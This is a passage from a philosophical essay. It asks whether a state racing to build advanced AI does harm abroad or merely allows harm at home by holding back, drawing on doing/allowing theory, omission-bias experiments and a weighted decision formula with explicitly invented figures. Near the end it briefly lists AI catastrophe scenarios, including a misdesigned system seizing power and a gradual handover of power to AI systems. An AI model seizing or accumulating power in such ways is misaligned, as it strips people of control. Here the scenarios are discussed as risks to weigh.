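| Barry and Øverland | Enables harm | Enables harm |

All of them would say that A merely allows harm if it never starts a programme. Giving B chips does not remove any protection, so the accounts of barriers in Rickless, McMahan, Hanser and Hall do not settle whether A then does harm or merely allows it. On Quinn's test A does harm, while Barry and Øverland would say that A enables it.

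Premise 2 is therefore true of a government that declines to build something, and probably true of one that closes a programme it would otherwise have to keep running. It is doubtful when a government's ban stops companies from protecting people. A government might reasonably treat such a ban as enabling harm and multiply the resulting deaths by a weight, u, between 1 and w. It should then hold back when wF is greater than uC. In the earlier example, F is one million, C is 1.5 million and w is 2, so A should hold back only if u is less than about 1.33. If w is 6, that threshold rises to 4. So if the weight on doing harm is small, even a small extra weight on enabling harm can defeat the case for a ban.

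### Whether a ban ties citizens' hands

A more direct argument is that a ban makes A responsible for what B does. In *Doing, Allowing, and the State*, Hosein imagined a man whose attacker is trying to break his legs with a baseball bat. The man could parry the blows with a cricket bat, but someone ties his hands, and the attacker breaks his legs. Whoever tied his hands did not break his legs but seems to share responsibility.

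States similarly restrict people by limiting *self-help*, or what people may do to enforce their own rights. Hosein gives the example of a divorced mother who has good reason to believe that her son's father, who has custody, is abusing him. The law forbids her to rescue the boy herself. If the authorities act too slowly and he suffers brain damage, the state may seem as responsible as if one of its officials had injured him.

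Hosein noted that this argument covers only harms that people could have prevented themselves, and many victims are too weak to fight back or have no warning. Most citizens would be equally unable to defend themselves if a foreign state attacked them with advanced AI. A family, for example, could not hold off B's drones with software from a local company. The argument is stronger for a hospital that had the money and staff to protect itself with a better system but could not buy one because of the ban.

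He also denied that the state is like the person who ties the man's hands. That person wrongs the man, but a state does not normally wrong people by limiting self-help, because everyone is safer when one impartial body enforces the law. Each citizen bears some risk for a benefit they all share. Hosein argued that if it is fair to impose this risk, the state does not wrong the people who turn out to be unlucky, so it is not complicit in their injuries.

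This defence only partly fits a ban on dangerous AI. The ban protects A's citizens from their own companies' systems, but in the case of A and B its main purpose is to protect people abroad. A citizen could object that she is bearing a risk for somebody else's benefit.

A has a better reply. Suppose the man with the cricket bat could parry the blows only by swinging it through a crowd of children. Someone who held his arms would leave him defenceless, but would not stop him from doing anything he had a right to do. Similarly, if it is wrong to endanger foreigners by racing, A's citizens were never entitled to be protected that way. The ban is still more than a failure to help them, but it becomes easier to justify. The reply won't persuade anyone who thinks racing is permissible, because it assumes that the case against racing is sound.

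Hosein also considered an argument from the social-contract tradition. Thomas Hobbes wrote that subjects exchange obedience for protection. If so, a state may limit self-help only if it accepts a duty to protect people in return. Similarly, a state may lock up a criminal, but it must then feed him and keep other inmates from attacking him, because he can no longer look after himself.

Hosein accepted that the state has such duties but denied, as he did in the case of the poisoned boy's mother, that breaking them is as bad as doing harm. So a ban does not by itself falsify premise 2, but if A takes one means of defence away from its hospitals, it should help them find others, such as backup systems that work offline or better security for the software they already have. If A imposes the ban and spends nothing on defence, its citizens have a much stronger complaint.

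### A state that helped to start the race

So far B has been a danger that A did not create. But suppose that ten years ago A's leaders announced that they would dominate the world through AI, A's laboratories published the methods B now uses, and B began its own programme out of fear. If A now holds back and B attacks, A's earlier conduct will have helped to cause the harm, so A will not merely have failed to prevent it.

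The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Jason Hanna have written about people who let themselves do harm. Hanna's case is the poisoner who can still warn her victim. In one of Persson's, a woman with her finger on a gun's trigger feels a spasm coming on, and if she does not suppress it, the gun will go off and kill someone. Letting the spasm happen falls somewhere between shooting that person and watching somebody else do it.

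Two ideas seem to explain these cases. One is that people have a special responsibility for what they themselves do, which is why the poisoner must warn her own victim before she saves strangers. The other is that what people do now matters most, which is why she may not run someone over on her way to give the warning. Persson found both suspicious. He thought it self-indulgent to care more about one's own wrongs than about everyone else's, and he saw no reason why the present should be so important. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm* (2025), Hanna argued that explanations of these cases tend to go too far. If they show that letting oneself do harm is worse than allowing harm, they also seem to imply that letting oneself do harm is as bad as doing harm.

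Unruh, in *Letting Climate Change*, argued that agents in public life often let themselves do harm, because long chains of causes give people many chances to intervene. If a government pays for coal-fired power stations, and fifty years later it could prevent the damage but doesn't, it lets itself do harm. This requires that the agent can make a difference and is still the same agent. A city council meets both conditions if it bought faulty railway switches and never replaces them. A pressure group that could have made the council replace them, but had no part in buying them, only allows the resulting accidents.

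A state usually remains the same agent when its government changes, so A's new leaders cannot disown what the old ones did. But if private companies published the methods without the government's involvement, A is more like the pressure group.

Unruh treats letting oneself do harm as a kind of allowing harm, which a special obligation makes worse. People who wrong others by putting them at risk owe it to them to prevent the harm. This obligation is strong enough that the poisoner must help her victim before helping strangers, but not strong enough to permit her to kill a bystander, so it avoids the difficulty Hanna raised.

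The duty to prevent harm that one's own earlier act would cause may hold even for people who did nothing blameworthy. If somebody else had put arsenic in the sugar jar, the woman who used the sugar would still have to hurry back once she found out. So A can't excuse itself on the grounds that its researchers published their methods in good faith.

A also does not have to be certain that it caused the danger. Unruh imagines a woman who cannot remember whether she put arsenic or sugar in the tea. She may go back and pour the tea away, even if this means leaving five strangers to die of poison, and even if she is only 75% sure that it was arsenic. A will never know exactly how much its announcement influenced B, but it can have good enough evidence to act on. If B was probably going to build advanced AI anyway, A's obligation is weaker.

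### What such a state owes before the harm occurs

A state that provoked its rival owes its own people more than a state that did not. It should protect them from B before it spends money on good causes unrelated to the race. It should also try to undo the provocation, for example by withdrawing the threat that alarmed B and offering terms that do not simply preserve its own lead.

But A's past conduct does not make it more permissible for A to race. In another of Hosein's cases, five people are drowning because a villain sank their raft with a harpoon that someone else gave him. The supplier has an especially strong duty to save the five, but he still may not run over a man lying in the road to reach them. If racing does harm to foreigners, A is in the supplier's position. The more A is to blame for the threat from B, the harder it must try to protect its citizens, but it may use only means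 that do not endanger anyone else.

A also has obligations to people abroad, because the race it helped to start exposes them to accidents with both countries' systems. If A learns how to stop a dangerous system from escaping, it owes them that knowledge, as the poisoner owes her victim a warning. A may not withhold it when money is short, as it might cut foreign aid.

The question is more complicated if A is already racing. In a case of Hanna's, a woman did something last week that is about to kill five people. She presses a button that will save them but kill someone else. She then finds a second button, which would spare that person but put the five back in danger. Hanna thinks that opponents of doing harm must tell her to press the second button, because it would be very odd to forbid her to start something and then allow her to let it continue when she could easily stop it. Unruh replies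 that the five are no longer in danger, so pressing the second button would threaten them again, but does not decide between the two answers.

A faces a similar choice if it provoked B, began to race to protect its people, and is now considering stopping for the sake of people abroad. Hanna's answer seems better for most of the race, because the first button has already made the five safe, whereas A's programme protects nobody until it produces a working defence. If A stopped before then, it would only be withdrawing its own unfinished protection, which counts as allowing harm on McMahan's test. Unruh's reply is stronger once the defence is running, though even then A might be able to keep the defence and stop developing anything more dangerous.

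Unruh adds a third button, which the woman can press beforehand to disable the second. A government would do much the same if it passed a law forbidding its successors to pause AI development. Anyone who thinks A should stop a race it was wrong to start has a reason to oppose such a law.

These obligations may begin before a state has done anything wrong. Unruh thinks that someone who tends to drive drunk should order a taxi before she goes out, even if donating the fare could have saved a life, because she can foresee that she will otherwise endanger people. If A's leaders know that they will panic and abandon their safety tests once B draws level, they owe the people they would endanger some precautions now. While A is still a year ahead, they could give control of the tests to a body that they cannot easily overrule.

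## Objections to the distinction and experiments on how people apply it

Every comparison so far has given the deaths a state causes a weight, w, greater than 1. Some philosophers think the difference between doing and allowing harm has no moral importance in itself, so w should be exactly 1. Premise 3, the usual priority, and premise 7 would then lose their support. In the original example, A would race regardless of whether each course counted as doing or allowing harm.

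### Two men and a bathtub

The best-known argument for this view comes from *Active and Passive Euthanasia* (Rachels, 1975). In 1973 the American Medical Association had condemned mercy killing but accepted that a dying patient could go without extraordinary treatment. Rachels thought this made no sense, and compared two men who will each inherit money if a six-year-old cousin dies. Smith creeps into the bathroom and drowns the boy. Jones creeps in to do the same, but sees the boy slip, hit his head and fall face down in the water. Jones stands ready to push the boy's head back under, but the boy drowns without his help.

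Rachels thought that neither man behaved better, and that it would be grotesque for Jones to plead that he only let the boy die. He concluded that killing is no worse in itself than letting die. He thought it seems worse because most killings people hear about are murders, while most cases of letting die involve doctors acting out of kindness. A supporter of racing in AI could similarly argue that harm abroad may seem so bad because people picture a greedy or reckless state, and that a government racing out of fear for its citizens is neither.

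Some philosophers deny that Smith, who drowned the boy, and Jones, who let him drown, are equally bad. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Frances Kamm asks us to imagine that we could bring the boy back to life by killing the man in the bathroom. She thinks it would be permissible to kill Smith but not Jones. For states, the comparable question is who should pay compensation. If an AI system wrecked a foreign hospital, most people would expect the state that released the system to pay before a state that had failed to stop it.

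Warren Quinn concedes more to Rachels, and his reply is more useful here. He uses the example of a police break-in to argue that blame depends far more on motive and expected harm than on how hard the act is to justify. Smith and Jones have no justification, so they may be equally to blame even if killing needs a much better justification than letting die. But State A does claim a justification, the safety of its people, and premise 3 is about whether it is good enough.

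Shelly Kagan, himself a critic of the distinction, doubts that a single pair of cases can show anything about killing in general. Rachels assumes that a factor which matters anywhere must make a difference everywhere, as if moral factors were simply added together. But they may combine in other ways. If doing harm multiplies the strength of the victim's claim, it makes no difference when the victim has no claim, as when someone kills an attacker in self-defence. This doesn't explain Rachels's bathtub case, since the boy has a full claim to live. But an equally well-matched pair might support the distinction, and then the two pairs could not both settle the question.

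### What Wilfred has reason to care about

Carlsmith describes a pair of cases in *Shouldn’t it matter to the victim?* Maria is driving to hospital and will die unless she gets there soon. In one version, Wilfred is lying hurt at the roadside and will die unless she stops to help. In the other, he is healthy but stuck in the middle of a narrow bridge, and she can get past only by running him over. One of them will die in either version, yet it seems permissible for her to leave him at the roadside but not to run him over.

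Carlsmith takes this reaction seriously but can't find anything that would justify it. Wilfred objects to death because of what he would lose, and he wouldn't give up anything to die one way rather than the other. Suppose Maria sees him from far away and can't tell whether he is on the bridge. She must die if he is, but may live if he isn't. So the difference must be very important, but it is hard to say to whom. A friend of Wilfred's would do better to give money to his children than to spend it making sure that, if an avalanche killed him, a bystander had merely allowed it.

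It would be circular to answer that Wilfred has reason to care about being wronged, because the dispute is about whether Maria wrongs him more by killing him. Maria also doesn't seem to have an interest in not killing that is worth more to her than her life. That leaves the view that Wilfred simply has a stronger claim not to be killed, though neither of them has any reason to care about the difference. Carlsmith finds this picture of morality alienated.

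A farmer in a country with no advanced AI seems to be in Wilfred's position. She has as much reason to fear death from a system that A released as from one that A could have stopped.

The objection weakens the case for restraint more than the case for racing. Carlsmith agrees with the philosopher Ketan Ramakrishnan that it need not apply to duties towards family and friends, because people do have reason to care about those relationships. If shared citizenship is such a relationship, the objection removes the extra weight on deaths abroad but leaves the extra weight on compatriots' lives. Goodin, who treated citizenship as a way of assigning protectors, would doubt that citizenship qualifies.

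Carlsmith directs the objection only at the idea that the distinction matters in itself. He thinks there are overwhelming practical reasons to keep the rule against harming people in most of everyday life. States also have practical reasons to keep it. A government can inspect its own laboratories and switch off their systems, but it can't do either in a rival's country. A rule that each state must first keep its own systems from killing people therefore gives the job to the government best able to do it.

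A reader who commented on the essay gave another practical reason. People can create a crisis, or lie about one, and then offer to solve it by sacrificing somebody else. A government that wants to race for other reasons can likewise exaggerate how close its rival is, but it gains less from this if a threat at home does not excuse harm abroad. Any practical defence has a weakness, because a rule justified by its good effects may have to give way when breaking it would clearly do more good. A supporter of racing will say that the AI race is such a case.

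### Whether the deeper defences work for a state

Quinn's argument that people's bodies must be their own suggests an answer to Carlsmith. Wilfred may not care how he dies, but while he is alive he has reason to care whether he can refuse to let others use up his body for their benefit. He can also consent, which is why Quinn's right is a right not to be harmed against one's will. Carlsmith might reply that this is still a practical justification, since it appeals to the benefits of a general rule. Either way, the argument depends on the victim's body and not on who does the harm, so the farmer has no more say over her life if a foreign ministry may trade it away than if her neighbour may.

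But Woollard also used ownership to defend people's freedom to allow some harm, and that half of the argument works less well for states. A state has no body, and its money and laboratories are supposed to serve other people. Its citizens, though, have lives of their own and pay for whatever it does, so it can still refuse some rescues on their behalf. Even so, a state has less excuse than a private person for allowing harm, and no better excuse for doing it. That would make w smaller for A than for Maria, but it gives no reason to think w falls to 1.

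Kamm defends the distinction by considering what the victim loses. When an agent lets someone die, the victim loses only the life he would have had with the agent's help, and helping him would have imposed on the agent. She thinks people have a stronger claim to what they have independently of an agent's efforts. The point about imposition is again weaker for a state. The point about independence applies well to states, and it separates the two groups that A might endanger. The farmer was not relying on A to keep her alive, at least if B would not have killed her anyway. A's citizens would lose a protection from B that they could have had only through A's efforts. They might object that they paid for those efforts, which makes the protection partly theirs. This objection is strongest when A shuts down a defence they already rely on, and much weaker when A declines to build one.

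Samuel Scheffler argued that people cannot do without some distinction like the one between doing and allowing. To hold themselves to a moral requirement, they must see themselves as in charge of their own conduct, and controlling their conduct is something they do. So they already treat what they do as specially their responsibility. He also argued that moral requirements must reflect this special responsibility. If morality told people only to bring about the best results, they would have to regard themselves and each other as tools for producing results. But people blame someone because she deserves it, whether or not blaming her does any good.

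States also hold each other responsible, as Nicaragua did when it took Costa Rica to court over a road, so Scheffler's first step seems to apply to them. His second step is doubtful, because there is nothing odd about regarding a government as a tool, and many people see it as a means of making its citizens' lives go better. The officials who run it are still people who answer for what they do, so the argument may apply to the state through them. Even then, it would not show how large w is, or whether racing counts as doing harm or allowing it.

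### A line that fits and matters

Scheffler left open how to draw the line between doing and allowing harm. Kagan thinks nobody can draw one that both classifies cases as people ordinarily do and picks out something important. A man who goes away for the summer and leaves his houseplants without water causes their death in a good sense of the word, because they would have lived if he had watered them. This counts against the obvious proposal that a person who does harm causes it, while a person who allows harm does not.

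Kagan also tried tests based on what would have happened without the agent, and found that they misclassify cases such as the king who lets his brother starve. If the test is instead whether the harm would have happened had the agent responded differently, the distinction between doing and allowing disappears. Someone who watches Maude drown could have saved her, so he would count as having drowned her.

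Alan Donagan proposed asking what would have happened if the agent had been unable to act at all, as if she were asleep. Jonathan Bennett replied with the case of Henry, who feels a spasm coming on that will jerk his hand into an alarm button unless he holds it still. If he does, Donagan's test implies that he makes the alarm stay silent, but he seems only to refrain from setting it off. The test is even stranger when applied to a government. If A's government were unable to act, its companies would keep racing, at least for a while, under property and contract laws it had made earlier, so it is hard to call their racing the course of nature.

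Bennett's test draws a clear distinction, but he thinks the distinction has no moral importance. Woollard comes closer to meeting Kagan's challenge because she connects the distinction to what belongs to whom. Her account applies clearly when A's own system escapes and kills people, but much less clearly when A's speed frightens B into carelessness. So an argument for restraint that relies on escape is less vulnerable to Kagan's challenge than one that relies on provocation.

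### Six hundred patients

Kagan's challenge assumes that ordinary judgements are worth fitting a theory to, and some psychologists have given reasons to doubt this. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two plans for fighting a disease that would otherwise kill 600. One group could save 200 people for certain or take a one-in-three chance of saving all 600, with a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the certain option. A second group could accept 400 deaths for certain or take a one-in-three chance that nobody would die, with a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Only 22% chose the certain option, though it had the same outcome as the first group's, with 200 people living and 400 dying.

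Kahneman and Tversky concluded that people mind a loss more than missing a gain of the same size, and that the wording of a choice affects which of the two they see. Some philosophers suspect that the distinction between doing and allowing harm is the same effect. They think killing seems worse than letting someone die because people see the first as taking a life away and the second as failing to give one.

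The same thing could easily happen with AI. Suppose A holds back and B is ahead two years later. A's opposition can say the government has lost the lead, which sounds like taking something from the citizens. The government can say A never gained the lead it would have needed to be safe, which sounds like failing to provide something. Both describe the same outcome, but the baseline is A's position today in the first description and A's position two years later in the second.

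Kamm replies with a case in which everyone stands to lose. Poisonous snakes are about to overrun a town and kill anyone without protection. A driver is taking five healthy people to hospital for anti-venom, and can get there in time only by running over a healthy person who is blocking the road. Any of the six who died would lose a life they now have, yet running over the one still seems wrong. The foreigners and compatriots in A's choice are also all alive now, so an aversion to losses gives no reason to favour either group.

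Kamm adds that the correct baseline is normally what would happen if the agent did not intervene, and that careless wording cannot change it. Colombo objects, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that this helps only those who already accept a particular account of the distinction. Colombo still thinks that people's reactions are reliable in standard cases, such as pushing a swimmer under, and less reliable when the case is unusual or poorly described. A race to build advanced AI is an unusual case, and most descriptions of it leave out a lot.

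### When the verdict comes first

People may also call something doing harm because they have already decided it is wrong. *Moral appraisals affect doing/allowing judgments* (Cushman, Knobe and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2008) reports two experiments that tested this. Knobe describes the materials from one of them in *Person as scientist, person as moralist*. Dr Bennett disconnects an unconscious homeless man from a respirator, without which he will die. The doctor does the same thing and hopes for the same result in both versions of the story, but his reasons differ. One group of participants read that he wanted the man to die with dignity, and another that he thought the "bum" deserved to die and was wasting his time. The first group tended to say that the doctor allowed the man's life to end, and the second that he ended it.

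People's existing opinions can have a similar effect. Among participants who read about the kind doctor, those who disapproved of euthanasia in general were less willing to say that he allowed the death.

Others have since found the same pattern. Rodríguez-Arias and colleagues studied 184 medical students and professionals and 122 laypeople in *How do people use ‘killing’, ‘letting die’ and related bioethical concepts?* (2020). When a patient wanted to die, participants treated her illness as the cause of death and said the doctor allowed it, but when she didn't want to die, they treated the doctor's behaviour as the cause.

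Phillips, Luguri and Knobe, in *Unifying morality's influence on non-moral judgments*, reused materials from earlier studies. They proposed that when people disapprove of an action, they think it more relevant that the agent could have done something else, and this makes the agent seem to have done the harm rather than allowed it. To test this without any moral difference between conditions, they gave everyone the same morally neutral story. Some people summarised it, and others wrote a paragraph about what else the agent could have done. The second group was more inclined to say that the agent did something rather than merely allowed it.

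None of these experiments concerned AI policy, and a doctor's choices at a bedside are not much like a government's. But if the effect carries over, a critic who already condemns racing may call it doing harm for that reason, and then offer premise 1 as grounds for condemning it. The lack of consent abroad could also be counted twice, first by making racing look like doing harm and again by making the harm harder to justify. Supporters of racing may err in the opposite direction. Baron, Ritov and Greene wrote in 2013 about the duty people feel to support their own nation, and someone who feels it strongly may be too ready to say that racing only allows harm. An American who thinks that the United States merely allows harm by racing can test that view by asking whether China would also merely allow harm by doing the same.

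Knobe distinguishes two explanations of such results. One is that people understand doing in purely factual terms, but a wish to blame someone distorts how they apply the concept. The other, which he prefers, is that moral considerations are part of how the concept works. One piece of evidence for it comes from patients whose brain damage leaves them with very weak emotional reactions. They were as ready as anyone else to say that a company chairman who didn't care about the environment harmed it intentionally but helped it unintentionally. That study was about intention, though, so it supports his view of doing and allowing only by analogy.

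People can correct their classifications by being more careful if the first explanation is right, but not if the second is. In that case, an argument that starts from the ordinary word "doing" may already contain part of its conclusion. Even then, disapproval does not determine how people classify every case. People agree that a woman who shoots an attacker in self-defence kills him, and that parents who do not feed their baby let it die, though they condemn only the parents.

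In *Intention, temporal order, and moral judgments*, Sinnott-Armstrong, Mallon and colleagues found that people's views of whether an act was wrong depended on what the agent intended, while whether they called it a killing depended on the order in which its good and bad effects occurred. They inferred that people do not base the moral judgement on the classification. If that is also true of AI, proving that racing is doing harm may change fewer minds than philosophers expect.

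### The cart and the rock

In *Doing, Allowing, and Enabling Harm*, Barry, Lindauer and Øverland asked ordinary people about the three cart cases because philosophers disagree about removing barriers. They replaced Sue with John and Bill with Tom, and added a fourth case, in which John places a rock that stops Tom from escaping. In half of the stories, John knew what would happen and could easily have avoided it. In the other half, he could not have known.

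The three experiments each had 240 American participants, recruited online, with 30 for each story. Participants in the first had to choose between "doing harm" and "allowing harm", while those in the second could also choose "enabling harm". Those in the third rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that John should compensate Tom. In each cell of the table, the first figure is for the John who knew and the second for the John who could not have known.

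| What John did | "Doing", with two labels on offer | "Enabling", with three labels on offer | Should compensate (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushed the cart | 83%, 57% | 13%, 53% | 6.2, 4.9 |
| Did not place a rock | 10%, 7% | 20%, 17% | 4.3, 2.6 |
| Placed a rock in Tom's way | 60%, 40% | 53%, 77% | 6.0, 2.6 |
| Removed the rock | 63%, 20% | 37%, 63% | 5.9, 2.5 |

Barry and colleagues concluded that people recognise enabling as a third category. The results for placing and removing rocks support this, since participants were divided over those cases when they had only two labels. But more than half also chose "enabling" when John innocently pushed the cart himself, which is one of the clearest cases of doing harm. Some may have used the word to mean that he did the harm but was not to blame.

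The results on compensation bear more directly on restraint. People thought John owed about as much compensation for removing the rock as for pushing the cart if he knew the danger, but no more than for failing to place a rock if he didn't. A government that bans protective AI work knows that a rival may take advantage, so many of its citizens might think it owed them as much as if it had harmed them. But the John who knew the danger would have lost nothing by leaving the rock alone, while A can avoid the ban only by accepting more danger to people abroad. A fairer test would give John a good reason to move the rock, such as another cart rolling towards somebody else.

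### How strong the preference is

Psychologists call the tendency to judge harmful actions more harshly than equally harmful omissions *omission bias*. Yeung, Yay and Feldman combined 49 results from 21 samples in *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2022). The average difference was 0.45 standard deviations, a moderate effect, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.14 to 0.77. It was larger when people judged morality and blame than when they made decisions. Tests for publication bias, which arises when journals prefer striking results, gave mixed results, but the effect remained after most corrections. There was also some sign that the effect depends on whether the person's role made her responsible for the victim, which is relevant to governments because they have such a role towards their citizens.

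Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020), in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, repeated a 1991 experiment with 313 Americans. In one story, a club tennis player knows that his opponent in the final is allergic to cayenne pepper, and that the house salad dressing contains it. In one version he recommends the dressing, and in another he says nothing when the opponent orders it. Each participant in the 1991 experiment rated every version, so they could see what the researchers were comparing, but in the replication each saw only one. People still judged the harmful action more immoral than the harmful omission, by a little under half a standard deviation.

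They also thought that the person who acted intended the harm more and did more to cause it. The finding about intention could lend some support to Rachels, who thought that motives explain why killing usually seems worse than letting die. The finding about cause fits Cushman and Young's (2011) argument that people condemn actions more than omissions mainly because they see the person who acts as the cause.

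The preference for omission is sometimes a mistake, as the word "bias" suggests. Early research concerned parents who preferred not to vaccinate a child even when the disease was at least as dangerous as the vaccine. Quinn's argument does not support those parents, because the same child bears both risks and is not being sacrificed for someone else. The preference may be reasonable in the case of racing, which endangers foreigners for the sake of compatriots. But A's own citizens, like the child, bear both the risk from A's systems and the risk from B's, so where only they are concerned, A should choose the smaller risk.

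Whether people apply the distinction may depend on whether they see the options separately or together. In *Principled moral sentiment and the flexibility of moral judgment and decision making*, Bartels had participants rate policies that knowingly damaged a resource to prevent greater damage, or that let the greater damage happen. When people saw one policy alone, those who believed in rules against doing harm rated the damaging policy differently from those who did not. When they saw both policies together, only the total damage affected their ratings. Bartels's result may not hold for human victims, and comparing the options does not always remove the distinction, since participants in the 1991 tennis experiment compared the versions and still judged the action more harshly. But the result suggests that a poll asking only about racing could get a different answer from one that presented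 racing and restraint together, with the expected deaths under each.

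## Which duty wins under each classification

A government comparing racing with restraint still has to consider both the size of each danger and whether it classifies each course as doing or allowing harm. Comparing wF with C covered only the case in which racing does harm and restraint allows it. That comparison also gave compatriots no extra weight and counted only deaths, although a conquest might take away the freedom of A's people without killing many of them.

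### The four combinations

Let D be the expected harm of every kind to foreigners from racing, and H the expected harm to compatriots from restraint. Let k be the extra weight on doing harm, as w was when only deaths counted. Let p be the extra weight on harm to compatriots, which reflects the state's special duty to protect them. A multiplies harm to compatriots by p, and any harm it does rather than allows by k. A should race only if the weighted harm from restraint is greater than the weighted harm from racing.

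If racing does harm and restraint allows it, A compares kD with pH. If racing allows harm and restraint does it, A compares D with kpH. If both do harm, A compares kD with kpH. The k cancels, so A compares D with pH, just as it does when both only allow harm.

| | Restraint allows harm at home | Restraint does harm at home |
|---|---|---|
| Racing does harm abroad | Race only if pH > kD | Race only if pH > D |
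| Racing allows harm abroad | Race only if pH > D | Race only if kpH > D |

Suppose one unit of harm is as bad as half a million expected deaths. The original example has one million expected deaths abroad and 1.5 million at home, so D = 2 and H = 3. Let k be 5, which is just enough to forbid killing one person to save five, and let p be 2. Both these weights and the death tolls are invented.

If racing does harm and restraint allows it, racing scores 10 and restraint 6, so A should hold back. Restraint scores worse in the other three combinations, by 30 to 10 if both courses do harm, by 6 to 2 if both allow it, and by 30 to 2 if only restraint does harm. With these figures, a supporter of racing needs to refute only premise 1 or premise 2.

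Now suppose racing would lead to four million expected deaths abroad, so that D is 8. A should hold back if racing does harm and restraint allows it (racing scores 40 and restraint 6), if both do harm (40 to 30), and if both allow it (8 to 6). It should race only if racing allows harm and restraint does it (8 to 30), so a supporter of racing has to refute both premises.

With H at 3, A should race under every classification if D is below 1.2 and hold back under every classification if D is above 30. The classification matters only when D is between those limits, which correspond to 600,000 and 15 million expected deaths abroad. The upper limit is k² times the lower one, here 25 times, for any value of p.

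The formula also defines "similar" in the usual priority. If racing does harm and restraint allows it, A must hold back unless H is more than k/p times D, which is 2.5 times with these weights. If p were as large as k, A could race whenever H exceeded D, and the usual priority would disappear.

Hosein and Lazar can therefore be read as disagreeing about which weight is larger, k or p. Dividing Lazar's invented figures for the meteor cases by 210, the weight of saving one stranger, gives a k of about 4.8 and a p of about 5.2. Because p is larger, the mother may deflect the meteor onto C. Hosein's fallback argument, that people may not kill outsiders even to save their relatives, implies that p is smaller than k within a family and smaller still within a nation.

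### Where the weights may not multiply

The formula gives compatriots the same extra weight, p, in every combination. This conflicts with Hosein's main principle in *Doing, Allowing, and the State*, under which special duties apply only within the limits set by other people's rights not to be harmed. Under that principle, p falls to 1 if racing does harm to foreigners but stays at 2 if racing only allows harm to them. It stays at 2 even if restraint does harm to A's citizens, because a duty to protect people is also an extra reason not to injure them.

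Hosein did not discuss a choice between doing harm to foreigners and doing harm to compatriots, but the principle seems to remove p there too. If a driver whose brakes have failed would be wrong to hit four strangers to avoid hitting three, the principle implies that he would still be wrong if the three were his cousins. Suppose D is 4. If both courses only allow harm, A should race, because pH is 6, which is more than D. If both do harm, p falls to 1 and A should hold back, because pH is then 3, which is less than D. This supports the earlier suspicion about premise 6, that a special duty to compatriots can more easily change whom someone should rescue than whom someone should run over.

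The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Kamm's *Principle of Contextual Interaction*, the idea that a moral factor can have different effects in different settings. If the principle is true, multiplying k by p is only a convenient guess.

Kamm's trolley cases give another reason to doubt that k simply cancels out when both courses do harm. In *Who Turned the Trolley?*, Kamm (2013) considers a driver whose brakes have failed and who will kill five people unless he acts. Kamm thinks the driver may steer onto a side track, where he will kill one person, but may not set off a bomb that would stop the trolley if a piece of it would kill a bystander. Kamm also thinks he may not press a button that topples a man off a bridge into the trolley's path. Judith Jarvis Thomson had proposed that a person must not kill five if he can kill one instead, and Kamm objects that this would require the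 driver to use the bomb.

Racing is more like setting off the bomb than like steering, because A would protect its own people by starting something new that might kill bystanders. So even if restraint does harm to compatriots, racing may need as much justification as it would if restraint only allowed that harm. With D at 2, A would then compare 10 with 6 and choose restraint. Someone who thinks the driver is permitted to set off the bomb can keep the simpler rule.

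The demanding comparison of pH with kD still applies when restraint seems to do harm only because A provoked B long ago. That provocation gives A no extra right to endanger bystanders now.

A government may instead treat the ban on doing harm as what Kamm calls a *side constraint*, which takes priority over producing a greater good. Its choice would then not depend on whether pH was slightly more or slightly less than kD.

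Rodin's *Justifying Harm* (2011) is closer to the formula. Rodin explains the justification of harm as a proportion between a shared set of moral variables. He thinks this proportion works differently when victims are *liable* to the harm, usually because they are responsible for a threat to somebody else, than when the harm is merely the lesser evil. People in countries that build no advanced AI are not responsible for the threat to A's citizens, so A could justify harming them only as the lesser evil.

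### Dangers to compatriots from racing, and to foreigners from restraint

The comparison so far leaves out S, the expected harm to A's own people from racing. Suppose S is 2.5, slightly less than the harm they face from restraint. A must multiply S by p, and also by k if racing does harm. With D at 2, racing now scores 2 + (2 × 2.5) = 7 if it allows harm, and 35 if it does harm.

Two more combinations now favour restraint, which scores lower than racing if both courses allow harm (6 against 7) or both do harm (30 against 35). A should race only if racing allows harm and restraint does harm.

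When the two courses are of the same kind, A should race only if p(H − S) is greater than D. Extra concern for compatriots therefore supports racing only to the extent that racing makes them safer overall. Here it makes them safer by half a unit, so p would have to exceed 4 to justify racing. If S were greater than H, no value of p would justify racing.

One could object that A should not multiply S by k, because its citizens, like the vaccinated child, bear both dangers. A could instead subtract S from H first and count the remaining 0.5 as the net harm of restraint to its citizens. That gives the same four answers, with restraint scoring 1 or 5, depending on its classification, and racing scoring 2 or 10.

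Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give reasons to think that S is large. They list several kinds of AI catastrophe, each of which could kill at least 100 million people or do comparable damage. The list includes a badly designed system seizing power, misuse, preventive war, a series of smaller disruptions that together bring down a society, and a gradual transfer of power to AI systems that people accept step by step. Teaching AI systems to do what their developers intend would by itself prevent only the first of these. They also think the dangers can return with each new generation of AI, so winning the race would not end them.

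One example is nuclear war. Nuclear powers deter each other because each could strike back after an attack. AI might make it easier to find an enemy's submarines and missiles, or to disable its command centres with fast autonomous weapons. A country that could no longer rely on being able to retaliate would have more reason to fire on an ambiguous warning. Racing leaves less time to negotiate safeguards against this. If A and B both had nuclear weapons, A's citizens would probably be among the first to die.

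Restraint may also endanger people outside A, since B might dominate other countries too if it wins. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum separate the claim that racing is in a state's interest from the claim that the state morally ought to race. They note that if everyone's interests count, the moral claim depends on that state's victory being much better for the world. Let T be the expected harm to other countries that A could prevent by racing, and suppose it is 3. T gets no extra weight from p, since these people are not A's citizens, and none from k if A merely fails to protect them.

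| Harms included | Racing does, restraint allows | Both do | Both allow | Racing allows, restraint does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D = 2, H = 3 | Hold back (10 to 6) | Race (10 to 30) | Race (2 to 6) | Race (2 to 30) |
| D = 8, H = 3 | Hold back (40 to 6) | Hold back (40 to 30) | Hold back (8 to 6) | Race (8 to 30) |
| D = 2, H = 3, S = 2.5 | Hold back (35 to 6) | Hold back (35 to 30) | Hold back (7 to 6) | Race (7 to 30) |
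| D = 2, H = 3, S = 2.5, T = 3 | Hold back (35 to 9) | Hold back (35 to 33) | Race (7 to 9) | Race (7 to 33) |

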